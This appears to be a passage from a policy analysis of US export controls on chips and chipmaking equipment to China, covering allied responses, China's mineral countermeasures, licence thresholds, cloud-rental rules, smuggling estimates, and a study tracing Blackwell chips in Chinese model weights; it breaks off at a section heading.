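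The December 2024 rule made it much harder to avoid US controls by designing out American parts. It covers foreign equipment that contains an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without American technology. Modern factory machines contain many chips, nearly all from factories that use American tools, so a toolmaker could replace every American pump and valve and still need a licence. The rule covers a wider range of foreign equipment bound for Chinese companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Commerce also ruled that a licence key for design software falls under the same control as the program it unlocks, so a supplier barred from exporting the program also cannot renew a subscription to it.

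The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. It applies to memory above a set bandwidth per square millimetre of the stack, and all HBM then in production exceeded that threshold. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because their South Korean factories use American equipment. This control works faster than a control on machinery because a Chinese factory cannot finish an AI processor without several stacks of memory.

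TSMC's response to a new US rule in November 2026 shows how a foreign factory can come to enforce US export controls. Chinese chip designers had been able to get high-performance processors by sending them through independent packaging companies, which could certify that a design fell below the US limits. Under the new rule, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), a foundry must presume that any logic chip of 16 nanometres or below with enough transistors is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer attests otherwise. Most Chinese designers can no longer rebut that presumption. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC said it would comply, and its sources told Reuters that it was halting affected orders from customers without US licences. Most Chinese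 designers will have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

The presumption also affects ordinary products. TSMC and Samsung told consumer electronics makers that some deliveries would stop while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. An industry source expected Washington to approve smartphone chips, but with delays. Requiring foundries to treat phone processors as possible AI chips leaves fewer loopholes, but it disrupts supply to customers who aren't buying AI chips.

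### Where Washington needs consent

In its December 2024 rule, Commerce exempted equipment from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and expected their governments to impose comparable controls. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. The United States therefore relies on Dutch and Japanese law to control the equipment, and mostly on its own law to control chips and memory.

The Dutch government has had a veto over EUV exports from the start. During Donald Trump's first term, an ASML machine was due to go to a Chinese customer, and its American content was too low for Washington to block the sale. According to Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rules covered much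 of what American companies could no longer sell to China, though they did not name the country.

The Netherlands and Japan restrict maintenance less than the United States does. American toolmakers may not service their machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which calls this a major gap. Lithography machines need regular replacement parts and skilled engineers, so service contracts keep equipment running that China could not buy today.

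South Korea's two memory makers have reason to stay on good terms with Washington because their large factories in China need American equipment. In 2025 the US Commerce Department replaced their open-ended permission to import it with annual approvals. Taiwan has followed American policy more closely by putting Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. Its government could in principle tell TSMC to ignore a US order, but TSMC could not run its factories for long without American machines and software, and most of its revenue comes from American customers.

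### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in Congress on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties followed with a companion bill. The bill would set allies a deadline and ban sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China. It would also name five Chinese companies in the statute (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and presume refusal of licences to supply them, including any subsidiary they create later, with equipment, spare parts or servicing. According to Tom's Hardware, an early version also banned sales of cryogenic etching machines, but an amendment removed that ban.

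After enactment, the government would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories, and Commerce would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries. If those countries declined, Commerce would have to impose American controls on their companies. The version senators have proposed for the annual defence bill allows one delay of up to 90 days, while the House text sets a 240-day deadline and bars officials from waiving the requirement for an ally whose rules are weaker in practice, according to Amuse on X.

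Supporters argue that China cannot make advanced chips without these tools. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee that approved the bill in April, predicted that China would be unable to do so for years to come (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). ChinaTalk points out that a statute would also bind later presidents, who could no longer trade the controls away. An ally that doubts whether Washington will act has less reason to wait if the law requires the president to act. But the president would also be unable to accept a partial offer, which is the main complaint of Amuse on X.

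European governments object to the method more than to the aim. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies and that his priority was removing the bill from the defence legislation, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, quotes the EU's trade commissioner as saying that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. Germany has a direct stake because Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors and Trumpf makes its lasers. Sjoerdsma has complained that Washington lets very advanced AI chips go to China while it asks allies to sell less, according to *ASML Aktie*. His complaint weakens the American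 case because the Dutch would be giving up revenue to limit a capability that American companies were helping to supply.

ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about a fifth of them in China, according to another *ASML Aktie* article on the same site. But the company expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, so it could probably sell many of the banned machines elsewhere. Service income from machines already in China would be harder to replace.

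Neither chamber had passed the bill by 3 December 2026. Investors expected a vote on the defence legislation around the middle of the month. In *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, Chen (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

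### Stopping machines or stopping chips

A ban on finished chips reduces the computing power a country can add this year, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many chips it can make later. To see how the effects of the two bans change over time, suppose a country has 1,000 units of computing capacity, imports 400 units of chips a year and makes 100 units itself. Its own output grows by half every year if it can buy foreign machines and stays at 100 units if it can't. If no chips wear out, its total capacity changes as follows.

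| Control | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 4,300 | 16,300 |
| Finished chips only | 1,100 | 2,300 | 12,300 |
| Equipment only | 1,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Both | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The chip ban reduces the country's capacity more than the equipment ban does for the first seven years, and less from the eighth year on. A government that expects decisive advances in AI within two or three years should therefore care most about finished chips, and one that expects a long competition should care most about equipment. The result depends on how good the target's own toolmakers are. If they could support growth of 20% a year, capacity under the equipment ban would reach 7,600 after ten years instead of 6,000.

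A ban on chip exports gives the target country's chipmakers a captive market, and a ban on chipmaking equipment stops them from expanding to serve it. If the country loses access to foreign chips but can still buy the equipment, it has both the motive and the means to build its own industry.

Equipment controls are weaker than the calculation suggests because the target can buy machines before the rules take effect. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, when its factories were buying ahead of tighter rules, compared with the fifth that ASML expects in 2026. The main way to limit the use of machines delivered before a sales ban is to ban servicing them. Commerce noted in its 2023 rule that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site to help run the machines. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein judge that the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity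 at its current level and make maintenance nearly impossible, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. They were assessing an early version that still included cryogenic etching, and their judgment assumes that Chinese engineers cannot learn to keep the machines running with local parts.

Chipmaking machines are easier to track than chips. ASML sells a few hundred lithography systems a year, each at least about the size of a bus, and its own engineers install them, whereas a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. But a single diverted machine can make chips for a decade or more.

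### China's hold over materials

China supplies materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it has restricted their export in retaliation. In December 2024, a day after the HBM and equipment rule took effect, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, and tightened its checks on graphite. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of rare earths, which manufacturers use in products such as strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders.

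China's leverage varies widely by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. If the elasticity of substitution between suppliers (s) were 3 for each mineral, a complete Chinese refusal to sell would make gallium 10 times as expensive, graphite 2.2 times and antimony 1.25 times. Shares of world output are only a rough guide to what American buyers could get, since they also have stocks, recycled metal and purchases through third countries. Refineries elsewhere could recover more gallium as a by-product of aluminium production, but building the capacity takes years.

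The rare earth controls led to concessions within weeks. In late May 2025 Commerce told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. Commerce withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments had agreed terms that included Chinese shipments of rare earths. The restriction lasted about six weeks, which was too short to cause Chinese designers serious trouble, so it does not show how well a longer restriction would work.

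In October 2025 Beijing went further and copied the American method, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or the equipment that makes them. Enforced in full, the rule would have given China some control over sales by TSMC, Samsung and ASML, which Washington regulates through their use of American technology. China has much less experience than the United States of policing transactions between foreigners, and it is not known how many would have complied.

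Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium and the other minerals for a year. The United States, also for a year, suspended a new rule that applied Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies. But China kept its general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China therefore still collects information about who buys its minerals and can slow deliveries without announcing anything.

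China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, though the record suggests their success was more limited. China won the suspension of new American measures, but the restrictions of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 on chips, machines and HBM all stayed in force after the truce.

### The Shenzhen meeting and China's response

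The truce came under strain on 16 November 2026, when Commerce announced the rule that closed the packaging route and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit.

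The meeting changed none of the controls and produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The Chinese account, reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, was that there would be an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that Beijing should hold off on rare earth controls, because reimposing them would destroy the truce and Trump was China's best hope of preventing further American restrictions.

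So far Beijing has done as she advised. On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, but only until 27 January 2027. The tariff truce and the pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls both run until 10 January. Extensions of about two months keep the threat of renewed restrictions near, but they also give American manufacturers time to build up stocks and find other sources.

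China has meanwhile acted in areas that the truce does not cover. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it answered earlier American measures with tighter controls on drones and their components and a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. On 30 November it imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Beijing cited national security, so it is unclear whether the robot controls are the countermeasures it had promised two weeks earlier. Hours later, three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. Washington had also just announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which it said it could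 double if trade talks collapsed.

American allies may not share in any relief China grants the United States. When China extended its mineral export relief for the United States, it was unclear whether Japan would get similar treatment for rare earths, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Japan makes many of the machines that Washington wants to keep out of Chinese factories, and its manufacturers would suffer if Beijing punished Japan for helping Washington.

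## Rules on selling and renting AI chips, and how they are evaded

A government that restricts powerful AI chips has to define "powerful" in numbers, and a designer can then build a chip that falls just below those limits. The United States revised its limits a year after introducing them in October 2022, and has since changed its policy on who may buy the chips several times. Chinese companies have meanwhile used restricted chips that were smuggled into China or rented remotely from data centers in other countries.

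### When a chip needs a licence

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the peak number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many, so the result is the same. An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and 36,000 for the B200, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

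Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 slowed in the same way. Neither needed a licence. Engineers could make up for much of the lost speed by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less.

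In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could replace one H100 with ten small chips that each had a TPP of 1,600. Under the new rule a chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covers some weaker chips. A designer can stay outside the rule only by spreading modest performance over a large area of silicon, which makes the chip expensive for its performance.

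| Nvidia chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. It is a full-size chip with most of its computing power disabled, which puts its TPP just below the lower band's threshold of 2,400. But its memory is faster than the H100's. Running a model for customers (inference) often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at it than its TPP suggests.

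The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, also extended the licence requirement to many more countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through neighbouring countries. The Commerce Department would normally approve those licences unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. When some companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the department replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

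### From country caps to the H200

A chip sold legally to a third country can still end up serving a Chinese company. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to prevent this by limiting how many chips most countries could import. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 14,600 of Nvidia's later B300s, which each have a TPP of about 54,000. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

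The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For about a year, it was unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Commerce then issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

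Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. When Commerce began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, China had already imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

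President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect the following month. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the TPP limit. Commerce's earlier thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, the feature that had made the H20 so useful.

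The applicant must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule applies the more lenient policy only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. An application to export the same chip to the Singapore office of a company headquartered in Beijing still faces a presumption of denial.

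The government also takes 25% of the value of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, which they have to do anyway. It therefore earns money from sales of chips that Commerce had treated as a threat to national security a few months earlier. A buyer may reasonably conclude that the restriction is partly about price, and so have less reason to believe future threats to stop supply altogether.

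### Beijing's refusal and Nvidia's withdrawal

The US Commerce Department approved sales to more than ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. This was about 2% of its revenue.

Many of the chips did not reach their users. Chinese regulators withheld approval for large imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Reuters figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips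 would cost $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have delivered most of them earlier, buyers may not have paid yet, or the count may be too high.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* and The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for the sales, had left as chief executive a week earlier, and the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. An analyst quoted by CBS News thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The Commerce Department's case-by-case policy remains in force, so Nvidia could apply to ship again.

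In this period the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep the H200 out of China. The United States had offered to supply the chip, but China refused most of the offer to protect the domestic market for its own chipmakers. The refusal might suit a state that only wants to delay China's AI development, but it leaves little leverage for a state that wants to attach conditions to the supply of H200s.

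### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use better chips than the H200 by renting them outside China. One cluster in Malaysia had 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use and would cost more than $2.5 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). If the chips were B200s, their combined TPP was about 1.3 billion, well above the three-year total the abandoned caps would have allowed one country.

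The Commerce Department aimed to close this route with its interim final rule of 19 November 2026, which also led TSMC to halt some Chinese orders. Articles from the National Law Review and several law firms explain how the rule's data center provisions work.

If a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 B300s, the seller must find out whether the data center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a subsidiary is classified by the location of its ultimate parent. Each B300 has 54,000 TPP, so the cloud company could rent 222 of them to such customers without exceeding the limit. If the seller knows that the company will rent them more than that, the shipment needs a licence. The usual licence exceptions do not apply,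 and the Commerce Department reviews applications case by case.

In older chips, 12 million TPP is 757 H100s; the 758th goes over the limit. Dividing the TPP by the bit length gives the amount of work the chips can do. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of the peak, so a run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, would take

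10^26 / (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve the time to 5.3 years, which is still much too long. But the limit allows useful work on a smaller scale. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which 757 of these chips could supply in five months.

The National Law Review points out that the caps rule would have let one customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, over twice the new limit. The caps rule counted the chips a customer imported in a year, while the new rule counts the capacity available to Chinese companies at any one time, across all "linked" data centers that share work or balance their loads. An operator cannot stay below the new limit by splitting one large cluster among many small buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export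 Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to separate Chinese customers. If ten companies each rented 500 H100s, each would be under the limit, but their combined capacity would be more than six times the limit.

Commerce also expects the seller to find out how the data center screens its clients, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The limit also covers computing for a non-Chinese client that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up that sells access to its model to a firm in Shanghai could therefore create a licensing problem for the cloud company it rents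 from, and for that company's chip supplier. Ordinary cloud contracts do not give operators this much information about what their clients do.

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data center starts renting more capacity to Chinese customers a year later, Commerce treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips must get a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls it reasonable to read the term as including anything above 12 million TPP.

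Sellers need a licence to send controlled AI chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month who received which chips, how many and when. This exemption gives Microsoft or Google an advantage over a Malaysian competitor in Malaysia. Commerce will also weigh how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to help enforce the controls.

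The rule leaves Chinese companies some ways to use advanced chips. It does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* cites a recent deal between Tencent and Oracle as a sign that American companies can still rent out Blackwell hardware to Chinese ones. The rule also exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank videos or products, if the exporter files information with Commerce. This exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

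Commerce also claims that renting out chips in this way has sometimes been illegal since the October 2023 rule, which restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Commerce now interprets that phrase to include data centers whose main user is such a company. The National Law Review treats this interpretation as a surprise, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still described cloud use by Chinese customers as generally permitted. Companies that relied on that common understanding may now be liable for old contracts.

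Many countries can host a data center, so asking each government to refuse Chinese customers would require a large and fragile coalition. The rule instead works through chip suppliers. The world's cloud companies buy mostly from Nvidia and AMD, and both must obey the US government. The rule works best on operators who still want more chips. An operator with a full data center and no plans to expand has less to lose by ignoring it, though that operator still needs spare parts and support.

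Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If each chip costs about $70,000 installed, the forecast loss equals roughly 630,000 to 890,000 Blackwell chips a year. This is at best an upper limit on what Chinese companies would have rented, since it includes sales to other users in the five countries.

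### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers' methods vary, but in the large cases described in American indictments and press investigations, a company outside China typically buys servers as if for its own use, and intermediaries send them on to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so they are sold openly there. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for cards. These figures implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, although the researchers thought the data patchy and probably unreliable.

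The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose median is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and later reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made separate estimates for each stage and combined them.

To estimate how many chips were diverted from the supply chain, Epoch AI collected public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The upward adjustment is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted chips are discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80%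 plausible. A 25% discovery rate multiplies the reduced number by four, while the plausible range allows a multiplier anywhere from 1.25 to ten.

For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied an assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 by about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller. It added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The wide range for chips per seller makes this half of the estimate even less certain.

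| Estimate | Period | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
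| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree more closely than the evidence warrants because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI also took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. The combined interval is also narrower partly because it averages two uncertain estimates, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The lower end is better supported than the upper because the documented allegations alone come to almost 300,000, though two unresolved cases account for about nine-tenths of that.

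US prosecutors have indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. Epoch AI treats the full $2.5 billion as equivalent to about 141,000 H100s and assumes in its model that at least half reached China.

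The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. The company is under American scrutiny, but nobody has proved in court that the missing chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, so Epoch AI's model allows for none having been smuggled.

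Customs records are partial evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importing the servers is legal in China, so a Chinese buyer has little reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter has a strong one. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. However, two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods changing destination on the way, and these totals include servers without restricted chips.

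Individual shipments are easier to prove, but the documented totals are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. That is not much above the legal price, so these buyers apparently didn't pay a large premium for scarcity.

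Epoch AI estimates that a smuggled chip can cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If buyers can substitute fairly easily (s = 3), the price formula gives the same markup for a coalition that controls between a half and three-quarters of supply. American companies design nearly all of these chips, so smuggling makes the control much weaker than their market share suggests. But the price leaves out other disadvantages for the buyers, who get no warranty or official support and may struggle to assemble the thousands of identical, well-connected chips that a large training run requires.

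### Hardware traces in published weights

Estimates of smuggling do not show who used the chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, looked for evidence in open-weight models themselves. In a study published on 12 November 2026, he concluded that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group were originally developed on Blackwell chips, according to Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*.

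Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. A program generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this job among its processing units, and how many units it has affects where each random number ends up in the model. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training changes nearly all the random numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for words or symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced these unchanged numbers.

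The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports tests on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced none. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The study also correctly identified the hardware behind 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. A chance match on that scale is practically impossible, so the evidence about where the DeepSeek model's weights started is strong.

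The evidence is weaker on what happened after a developer created the initial weights. The developer could have trained the model on a different machine, although few would have a reason to. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce a similar pattern, but DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) also reports the study's caveat that its findings do not reveal where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

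Blackwell chips would leave the same trace whether they were rented in Malaysia or smuggled into Beijing. American officials have alleged that Moonshot AI used both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the company of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. He published no technical evidence, and DePue's study cannot show which source, if either, supplied the computing for Moonshot's models.

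DePue's group estimates that the five largest training runs could have used about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The group is not confident in these numbers, which depend on assumptions about how long each run lasted and how efficiently it used the chips. If they are roughly right, the five runs needed the equivalent of about 27,000 H100s, or 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled capacity, so a much smaller smuggling trade than Epoch AI estimates could have supplied them all. Renting the 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 from a foreign data center, however, would have meant using more than 13 times the new limit of 12 million TPP.

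Other Chinese developers appear not to have used Blackwells. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), the latest models that the study examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had traces of Hopper chips, and Meituan reports that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on its own specialised chips. The Vietnamese site adds that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked DePue's results. But by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code included data for only five sets of weights, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro not among them.

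## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI development

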